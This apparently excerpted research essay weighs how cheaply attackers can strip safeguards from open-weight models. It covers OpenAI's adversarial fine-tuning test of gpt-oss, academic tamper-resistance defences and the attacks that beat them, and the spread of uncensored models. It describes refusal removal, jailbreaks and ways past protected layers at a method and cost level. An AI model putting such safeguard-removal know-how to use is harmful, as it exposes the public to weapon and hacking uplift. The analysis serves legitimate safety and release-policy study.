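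The model did well on written knowledge and fell short on laboratory troubleshooting, which is closer to the hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. However, most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for an attack, so they measure only skills an attacker would need.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, though OpenAI cautions that the browsing software used with DeepSeek R1 makes that comparison somewhat uncertain. In longer design tasks and manual probing, SecureBio found gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

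Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to refusal removal and the browsing tool. Refusal removal is cheap, and the released gpt-oss could already browse, so an attacker with much less than $1 million might have obtained most of the same gain. This makes it harder to learn from the test what a large budget adds.

### Hacking results

Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on professional challenges, but within the margin of error, and scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the five cyber ranges unaided.

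The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so the attackers gained nothing by removing refusals. Browsing didn't help much either, as the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

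An attacker can also let the model try again. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the success rate after k attempts:

success rate = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1. A lower α means the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each extra attempt helps less. OpenAI estimated from this curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

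If each attempt used 100,000 tokens, all 367 would cost only about $150, even at the price quoted earlier for Inkling, which has eight times as many active parameters. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching open-source code for flaws, but they expect the number needed to deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate is therefore more reassuring about break-ins than about the search for new vulnerabilities.

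### The decision to publish

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level in biology or hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level, even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system. OpenAI also concluded from the results that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

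In the original study, Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead write that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited.

If OpenAI had finished its tests a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance over other open models. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, too late for SecureBio's question sets, but in its own comparisons OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

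The rival models did not receive the same malicious training or tools. This is a gap in the study, but it makes the marginal-risk finding more cautious, because any improvement from that training would have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. The researchers did use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and repeated sampling on rivals that refused to answer. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was significantly ahead of the open models even before the attack, so OpenAI's case depends on the combined results of the tests.

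Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of small improvements could take open models past the High level without any single release looking like a large step. OpenAI guards against this with its first question, which sets an absolute limit.

### Seven figures and the cost of training gpt-oss

A seven-figure budget ranges from $1 million to just under $10 million. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, so we can compare the attacker's compute directly with the developer's. In the table, we assume a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

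| GPU budget | H100-hours | Share of gpt-oss-120b's training |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 400,000 | 19% |
| $5.25 million | 2.1 million | 100% |
| $10 million | 4 million | 190% |

At the late November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour, a seven-figure budget would rent between 16% and 161% of the computing used in the training run. An attacker in the upper half of OpenAI's range could rent at least as much as the run used. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took just over a tenth as many hours, which would cost a little over $500,000 and be affordable for any seven-figure attacker.

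The assumption that the attacker can't train such a model from scratch must then rest largely on the attacker's limited skill. That is reasonable, because the 2.1 million hours exclude failed experiments, the collection of trillions of tokens of text and the research behind the methods. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called the model "the result of billions of dollars of research". The figure is promotional, and much of the research presumably served OpenAI's other products too, but a newcomer with $5 million could not expect to copy gpt-oss at the first attempt.

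Still, OpenAI's attacker is unusual, because anyone who can run reinforcement learning on this scale already has many of the skills needed to train a model from scratch. The description could fit a criminal group that has hired a few good engineers, but it fits a major state program badly, because the state could train its own equivalent model for several million dollars.

### What OpenAI spent, and what it didn't try

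OpenAI hasn't published what its attack cost. The study doesn't report GPU-hours, token counts or the number of training steps, and the model card lists cost estimates as follow-up work. The seven-figure sum describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind, and readers can't tell whether the biology run used $50,000 of computing or $5 million. This weakens the test considerably, because a failed attack is evidence about restoration cost only up to the amount the testers spent.

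OpenAI had a reason to think that more computing would bring little. It had put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before release, so the researchers expected further training to produce gains in the dangerous subjects but no large jump in general ability. In biology, they also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve the scores.

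Data may have limited the attack more than computing power did. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as relatively small and incomplete, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. If an expert-written exercise costs $500, as assumed earlier, $1 million would buy 2,000 new hacking challenges, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used. An attacker who bought them would need a data budget in addition to the GPU budget that OpenAI stated.

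OpenAI also did not try training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the training data, and concedes that doing so might have raised the scores further. By the formula used earlier, training gpt-oss on 300 million tokens, the amount used against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, would cost about $20 in computing, or a few times that if the GPUs ran inefficiently.

The researchers suggest that this attack might not bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. But that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of restoring the most dangerous documents, which an attacker would also have to find.

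In other respects OpenAI's attack was stronger than a seven-figure outsider could easily manage, because the company used its own reinforcement-learning system, internal biology data and exercises made with closed models. The researchers note that building some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. An outsider would have to pay extra to replace these resources or do without them. We can't tell whether these advantages outweigh the attacks that OpenAI left out.

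### The outside reviewers

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the 22 suggestions and later published an account of its review (METR, 2025). OpenAI had asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but kept its conclusions.

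Several of METR's requests improved the attack or made it easier to judge. METR wanted training data closer to the protocol-debugging test, and OpenAI added the exercises with errors inserted by o3. METR also asked OpenAI to clarify how much computing, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have, and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented.

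The sixth, which OpenAI only partly addressed, was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first replied that it makes this judgement through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI thus gave a range for the release rule's attacker budget, B, but did not disclose the dangerous level, K, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to failing.

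The fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been fairly close to the High threshold. OpenAI used o3, which it had judged to be below High, as a reference point. But METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the judgment that o3 was below High depended heavily on that test. OpenAI rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, arguing that it gave a safety signal no other test provided. That decision was sensible, and OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 again fell short of the experts.

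OpenAI rejected two other urgent recommendations. The first was to apply best-of-N scaffolding, which picks the best of several attempts, to every test. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little gain on the rest. The second was to measure how much an attacker could gain by using an open model only for questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI's reason was that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so it would learn little about real malicious tasks.

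METR also notes in a footnote that the review did not consider actors with more resources than OpenAI's attacker who might make the model more dangerous, by accident or on purpose. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result. A criminal could then download it without paying for the training.

### After the release

The closed model that OpenAI used as its reference point, o3, is now far behind. In 2025, it could not finish even the easy cyber ranges on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for hacking, the level above High. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

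This progress doesn't overturn the 2025 finding, since High is meant to be a fixed level of danger, but it makes the finding less useful for newer models. Scoring below Astra would not show that a much stronger model is safe to release, and a model that scores above o3 could be above or below OpenAI's unpublished thresholds. In biology, OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss.

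The restoration cost may also have fallen since OpenAI ran its test in August 2025, because attackers can still get the gpt-oss weights and now have better tools. OpenAI used o3 to write protocol exercises, and an attacker can now use a better model, along with training methods and software that appeared after the test.

OpenAI relied on the study again in October 2025, when it released two open-weight models that classify content according to a written policy. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that these were versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned without extra biological or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case estimates still applied. This was reasonable, because an attacker could already download and modify the original gpt-oss. A release built on a stronger base model would need a new test.

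## The attack budgets used in tamper-resistance research

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss. Academic researchers who design safeguards to withstand fine-tuning usually test them with attacks that cost a few dollars. Their papers supply much of the published evidence on tamper resistance, so a developer who reads that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" needs to know how much fine-tuning the researchers tried.

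Researchers often set the attack budget by following earlier papers. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks with a limited number of steps "a widely adopted standard" and lists five earlier examples. Those that trained every weight stopped at 250 steps or fewer, while those that used low-rank adaptation stopped at 2,000 to 2,500. Each took about an hour of GPU time or less. *TokenBuncher*'s own attacks took between 1 and 1.83 hours on H200 GPUs. At the late November price used earlier, about $6.90 an hour, the most expensive of them cost about $13.

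Feng and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that their attacker can afford to fine-tune a finished chatbot but not to repeat the instruction training that turns a raw language model into one. They put that training at 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, roughly 270 to 1,400 times as many as their own attacks use. But 500 H100-hours cost only about $1,500, well within the $10,000 budget of an individual professional hacker on RAND's scale.

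### Training against a simulated attacker

Many of these safeguards come from adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks its own model and adjusts it to withstand the attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in simplified form is:

min over θ of [ max over δ in S of the average L(θ + δ) ]

θ stands for the weights the defender will publish, δ for the change an attacker makes to them, and L for how badly the altered model does at giving safe answers. The inner part finds the attacker's most damaging change. The outer part picks the weights for which that worst case is least bad. S is the set of changes the defender thinks an attacker can make, so this is where the attacker budget enters the formula.

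Fine-tuning has no natural limit on how far it moves the weights, so the defender has to choose one. The defender runs a simulated attack of T_train steps and uses the resulting change as δ. The real attacker then trains for T_test steps, which may be far more. The defender's training does not prepare the model for changes outside S, so the model may or may not stay safe once the weights move that far.

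The same study derives a limit on how far the defender's training can go wrong:

error ≤ η × [ M₁ × T_test + M₂ × G × (T_test − T_train) ] + smaller terms

The error is the difference between the direction the defender adjusts the weights in and the direction that would help most against the real attack, relative to the size of the latter. η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. M₁ and M₂ describe how sharply the attacker's and defender's gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) can change, respectively, as the weights move. G is the upper limit on the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's.

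The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. But the first term grows with the length of the real attack even if the simulation is equally long, so a longer attack leaves more room for error. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it explains how a defence could fail but doesn't prove that it will. The derivation also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the defender's simulation, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

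### The defences of 2024

Two defences from 2024 became standard examples. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing afterward. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful material toward random noise so that an attacker has less to recover.

Qi and colleagues soon retested both defences and found, as Zloczower and colleagues recount, that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the data could overturn the original conclusions. Most of these changes require almost no extra resources from an attacker, so a safeguard that survives one attack can fail against another with the same budget.

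*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field. People who proposed defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outside teams attacked them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with the largest attacks in ten earlier papers that tried to bring out hazardous biology knowledge. Four of the ten papers used 20 steps or fewer, and the longest attack, by Łucki and colleagues, ran for 3,000 steps. The table shows a selection of these attacks. Its last column is steps multiplied by batch size, which gives the number of examples processed, counting repeats. For the earlier papers this number is an upper limit, because the largest batch and the largest number of steps may come from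 different experiments.

| Work | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| TAR | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as the TAR paper used, but their model may have processed only a twentieth as many examples.

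### Longer and better-tuned attacks

In other areas of machine-learning security, researchers check whether an attack was strong enough by doubling its length to see if it does better. Zloczower and colleagues applied this idea to fine-tuning. They surveyed 15 defences and tested six of them on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack ran for 3,375 steps, which is three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They repeated each attack at three learning rates and measured the model at 21 points during the attack.

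All 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how useful the answers are for a harmful request. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many defences did little to delay the attack. By the formula used earlier, one of these attacks would cost less than $2 even if every example were 500 tokens long.

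A defence called VAA held on one model, Zephyr, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.43 on general tests, compared with 0.66 for the original. Other defences aim to ruin the model's general ability if someone trains it to be harmful. When Zephyr was defended with one of these, CTRAP, the attack lowered its capability from 0.57 to 0.50 but raised its harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52. Most attackers would probably accept that loss of capability. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their own attack was finite too, so VAA might have failed if they had continued.

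Hossain and colleagues varied the attacker's choices more widely, testing nine kinds of tampering on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. The limit matters because a model that complies with every request is of little use to an attacker if it has lost its knowledge. All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack.

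TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, but it also cut the model's knowledge test score, before any attack, from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Some of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would publish a model that had lost more than half its score.

Hossain and colleagues also showed that a small test budget can make a defence look more effective than it is. They designed a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, the attack left Qwen3-8B with a harmfulness score of 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

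An attacker who doesn't know the best settings has to pay for the search as well as the final run. But if one run costs $2, 40 runs cost $80, still well within the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for a hobbyist.

### Simulating longer attacks

If defences fail because they were trained against short attacks, the obvious remedy is to train them against longer ones. This takes a lot of computation with TAR, which simulates a new attack for every adjustment it makes to the model. Patcher, a newer method from the study that derived the error limit, simulates one 300-step attack and reuses the resulting change in the weights for 1,000 defensive steps. It runs this cycle 15 times in all. In the study's timings, this took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

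The researchers then attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps. On one standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 18% of the time against Patcher, 56% against ordinary safety training and 91% against TAR. Patcher was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to about 300, and then levelled off.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* presents this pattern as support for the error limit, but the limit explains only a small part of it. Going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the gap to a 2,000-step attack by 13%, from 1,950 steps to 1,700.

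The mix of data may explain more. The simulated attack used only harmful examples, four at a time, so the model processed 1,200 of them in 300 steps. The test attack mixed each harmful example with four mathematics problems, so it included about 1,600 harmful examples in 2,000 steps. Measured by harmful examples, the simulation was three-quarters as long as the test. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that Patcher would survive an attack several times longer than the ones it trained on.

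Patcher also lost most of its advantage over ordinary safety training when the attacker used one alternative set of harmful examples. The attack then succeeded 71% of the time against Patcher, compared with 76% against ordinary safety training. Using more examples weakened the defence too. Both changes take little effort when suitable data are already public.

### The cost of removing refusals

All the defences described so far are meant to preserve refusals, but they have barely raised the cost of removing those refusals. NTIA's 2024 figure was under $200, and more recent attacks on small models cost a few dollars.

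Making a model larger does little to protect it from harmful fine-tuning. In early tests on larger models, Hossain and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on 64 harmful examples and reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, higher than the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.83. A larger model needs more memory, so the attacker pays more per hour, but training on 64 examples doesn't take many hours.

Some attackers don't need to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised the success rate of harmful requests against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning. The resources needed to restore harmful behavior can therefore differ greatly between two of these models, but they don't have to include a training run for either one.

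Two attacks with the same budget can produce models that differ greatly in their usefulness to the attacker. Removing refusals with supervised fine-tuning sometimes damages the model, and a developer might hope that this damage would deter attackers. When Feng and colleagues used this method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at a common learning rate, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 89% to 33%. Reinforcement learning, with about the same amount of GPU time, produced a more harmful model and left the mathematics score at 89%.

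Feng and colleagues designed their defence, TokenBuncher, specifically to stop reinforcement learning. Such training works only if the model's attempts differ, because the grader has to reward some above others. TokenBuncher trains the model to answer harmful requests in nearly the same way every time. It also adds noise meant to make the model incoherent if an attacker pushes it toward other answers. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a reinforcement-learning attack raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 45.5% without the defence and left it at 0% with it. That is one of the strongest results in this literature. But the attacks ran for about 100 steps, and given what happened to other defences under longer training, a developer shouldn't assume that TokenBuncher would survive 1,000.

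### Removing knowledge instead

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* have held up better because they contain less knowledge for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens and tested it with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Three other models all picked the right answer to 32% of the questions from the answer choices alone, so the researchers excluded those questions. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the two filtered models scored 34% and 35%. Random guessing would score 25%.

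The 10,000-step attack used 305 million tokens, or two passes through a collection of 24,453 documents on the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice on all the weights and twice with low-rank adaptation. The filtered models resisted much longer than models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles how a trained model processes harmful material. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

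None of the defences, including the filter, withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little in such cases, since someone who can find the passage can also read it. That is true of simple facts, but a novice might still need help to understand a technical paper.

The experiment also withheld only a modest amount of knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 43%, which was 8 or 9 percentage points above the filtered ones but far below the 65% scored by Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open model of similar size. The result is good evidence that filtering makes knowledge harder to restore than refusal training does, but weaker evidence of how a filter would perform on a model that would otherwise have been expert in the subject.

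### The price of the *Deep Ignorance* attack

The earlier estimate of about $25 for this attack assumed about nine H100-hours, but the real attack was less efficient. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, apparently for each run, or about 34 GPU-hours. That would cost about $100 at the H100 price and $230 at the H200 price. Even at the H200 price, a hobbyist with $1,000 could run the largest attack in the study four times.

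Compared with safeguards added after training, filtering raises the cost of an attack from perhaps $10 to a few hundred dollars at most. O'Brien and colleagues accept this point, noting that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

The main expense is likely to be the data. The documents came from WMDP, a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert help, and that truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. In their test, the attacker received the documents free. The same attack could therefore correspond to a budget of $230 for a person who finds the data ready-made, or $50,000 for a group that has to collect it.

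Extra computing time would not replace the missing data. With $10,000 of H200 time, an attacker could train the model on about 13 billion tokens, but only by repeating the same documents about 85 times, and the later passes would probably add very little. The forum commenter's minimum for a serious attacker, 1% of the original training, would have been 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times the largest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran. Much of that would also have been repetition.

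A seven-figure attack budget makes little sense for a model this small. O'Brien and colleagues put its training at about 15,600 GPU-hours, which would cost about $46,000 at the H100 price. An attacker with $1 million and the right skills would do better to train an unfiltered model.

### Larger models

Training Inkling, a larger model, on the same 305 million tokens would cost about $150 in compute by the formula, or about $600 if the GPUs ran as inefficiently as they did in the real attack. Inkling also needs far more memory, which would raise the cost further. The documents would cost the same, so the total would hardly change for an attacker who had to collect them.

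It is much harder to predict whether the attack would work. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so 305 million tokens might restore more of the missing knowledge. They also contain more information about related subjects and reason better, which could help them fill gaps that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't.

A filter may also let more hazardous text through on a larger dataset. In tests on labelled documents, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of those it should have. An equally good filter applied to 45 trillion tokens, the amount Thinking Machines used for Inkling, would miss about 80 times as much hazardous text as in the original experiment.

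A large developer could use a more careful filter, since the whole filtering process in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of model size to future research, so a developer with a much larger model would have to attack its own filtered model rather than simply cite their 10,000 fine-tuning steps.

### Assuming that part of the model is out of reach

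A developer could also release most of a model and protect a small part of it. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add two layers to a trained model for this purpose. One layer blocks the training signal from harmful examples, so that fine-tuning on them has little effect on the layers before it. The other reverses the distortion the first causes in the model's output, so the model answers almost exactly as it did before. In tests on six combinations of model and dataset, harmful requests succeeded about as often after malicious fine-tuning as before release.

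Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 100 harmful examples. Renting an H100 for a full day would cost about $71. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, because they assume this would be "substantially more expensive than ordinary downstream fine-tuning". They give no figure when they make this assumption.

The defence depends on that exclusion, which the design gives reason to doubt. The two layers together leave the model's output almost unchanged, so the model should work about as well without them. An attacker who can edit the complete file might therefore need a smaller budget to remove the layers than to fine-tune the model.

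The actual cost depends on how the provider protects the layers. Huang and colleagues mention freezing, encryption, and merging the layers with other computation. Freezing is weak because whoever runs the training decides which weights stay fixed. Encryption could help, but the attacker's computer has to be able to use the layers whenever it runs the model. A provider could keep the layers on its own servers, but then nobody else could run the complete model independently, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Huang and colleagues say they are not offering a finished product.

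They also argue that an attacker with much greater resources could train a separate harmful model, which would make the protection less relevant. But there is a wide gap between someone with one GPU and someone who can train a competitive model from scratch. A criminal group with $1 million would often fall into that gap and could pay engineers to spend months attacking the protected part.

Chameleon was released without image output, which proved cheap to restore. A developer that relies on a protected component should therefore pay testers to try to remove or replace it, and report what the testers spent.

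### Where the choice of budget matters

The choice of attacker affects a release decision only if the restoration cost falls between the budgets under discussion. Refusals don't meet this condition, because if removing them costs between nothing and $200, a hobbyist, a criminal group and a state can all afford it. A developer can therefore treat the model as one that will answer anything and ask whether that model is safe to publish, without deciding which attacker to assume. Thinking Machines took roughly this approach with Inkling.

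The assumed budget matters a great deal for filtered knowledge. A hobbyist with $1,000 can pay for the computing but probably not for the data, while a group with $1 million can pay for both. The same is probably true of skills that a model lacks because it has had little practice, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, since the attacker has to buy or build exercises. A withheld component could be cheap or expensive to replace, depending on whether the rest of the model already contains most of what the attacker needs. General capability is beyond most attackers unless the model is small enough to copy cheaply.

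The studies described here tested many ways of spending a few dollars on GPUs, but the attacker always used existing data, so they provide the least evidence about the cases where the budget matters most. A more informative test of a filtered model would give separate teams $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 to find, buy or write training material, with enough computing time for each team to use it. The results would still go out of date if a group paid $100,000 for a good collection and then published it, because the next attacker would need only a few hundred dollars for computing.

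## How shared modified models and substitute models change the relevant budget

Once somebody publishes a modified model, later attackers can use it without training anything themselves. The release rule doesn't account for this because it compares the restoration cost with what a single attacker can spend. It also leaves out attackers who don't need to modify the released model because another model already does what they want.

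### One party pays and others download

Suppose restoring a withheld capability costs $60,000. A hobbyist with $1,000 can't afford that, but a security company might be willing to spend $100,000 on restoring the capability for its own work, and then put the result online. The hobbyist can now download it, so the budget that matters is the company's:

B_pub = max of b_i over all i in P

P is the set of parties who would publish a model with the capability restored, b_i is the most that party i would spend on restoring it, and B_pub is the largest b_i in P. If B_pub is at least the restoration cost, C, people with almost no money can get the capability by using the published model. A criminal gang that has $1 million but keeps its models private is not in P. If C were $250,000 and B_pub were lower, the gang could restore the capability for itself, but a hobbyist would still be without it. A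 release test should therefore assume the larger of B_pub and the budget of the richest attacker who works in private.

Even that may be too low, because publishers can build on each other's work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 744 uncensored models (ones without safeguards against harmful requests) made by merging existing models. Several small budgets can therefore add up to a larger one, even if the people involved never meet.

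### Who publishes altered models

Many people publish models without refusals. Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). They found 3,471 such models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026 by at least 1,055 producers, most of whom published only one. They also found 8,164 compressed copies that can run on ordinary hardware, about 2.4 for each model. After an automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new models, excluding compressed copies, rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

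Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. Their total is higher partly because three-quarters of the models are compressed copies, and it includes some models that never had refusals.

This is good evidence that copying happens, but mostly for a safeguard that almost anyone can already afford to remove. Of the 562 uncensored models whose makers described their training method, 523 were made with cheap methods such as low-rank adaptation. Only 39 were made by training every weight, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the cost. There is much less evidence that volunteers will give away a restoration that cost them $100,000.

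Companies might pay to modify an open-weight model and then share the result. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors, then published the weights. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages. At ten minutes per answer and $30 an hour, writing answers to those prompts would have cost $200,000. Few hobbyists could pay that, but anyone can download the result for free. According to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, the altered model kept its high reasoning ability.

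Perplexity restored political answers. A lawful company has little reason to publish a model that can help make a biological weapon, but it has more reason to publish one that is good at hacking, because security companies use such models to test their customers' defences. Lin and colleagues found 413 uncensored models whose descriptions mentioned offensive cybersecurity, including several series from companies. 10a Labs describes a company that paid the maker of a popular uncensored family to produce a new model, which other people then repackaged 73 times.

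A developer that considers only malicious groups when estimating B_pub may therefore leave out the best-funded publishers. METR's biology start-up, which publishes a retrained gpt-oss, would be one of them.

### Limits on copying

Criminals who have paid for an expensive model have good reason to keep it private, since publishing it would give their product to competitors. *Malla* (2024) found vendors wrapping uncensored models in services sold to other criminals. Customers pay a subscription to use the model but don't get the file. The operator can see what they ask, and police can shut the service down. But some forum users share their methods. Of 32 forum listings that Lin and colleagues examined, about 60% promoted applications built on uncensored models, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build such applications.

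Hosting sites can also remove files, though Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face intervenes only when users complain. By then, copies may be on other sites. A third of the uncensored models they found on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of those models were still circulating.

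Removing a shared model might work better when the model is very large. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and the most common models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Few volunteers can store and convert a model with trillions of parameters, so a host that acted within hours might remove it before many copies existed. A well-funded attacker who was watching for the file would probably still get it.

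The third limit is the skill needed to use the model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications became more common in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install, several months before the jump in the number of models. This suggests that inconvenience had been holding some users back. Software can remove that obstacle, but it can't provide a laboratory or the practical skill in biology that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

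Running a downloaded model for hacking costs little. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who downloads a restored model of similar size might pay about as much per attempt, however much someone else spent restoring it.

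### The cheapest of three routes

An attacker who wants a capability can alter the released model, train a new one, or use a substitute model. The effective restoration cost is the lowest of the three:

C_eff = min(C_alter, C_train, C_sub)

C_alter is the cost of defeating the safeguard, and C_train is the cost of training a model with the capability from scratch. C_sub is the lowest cost of bringing some other available model up to the dangerous level, K. It is close to zero if another model is already at K. The figures in the table are invented.

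| Safeguard | Altering the model | Training anew | Using a substitute | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $200 | $5 million | $40,000 | $200 |
| Strong | $250,000 | $5 million | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Very strong, with no substitute | $50 million | $5 million | None available | $5 million |

In the second row, the developer would gain nothing by making the safeguard stronger. In the third row, $45 million of the safeguard's strength is wasted.

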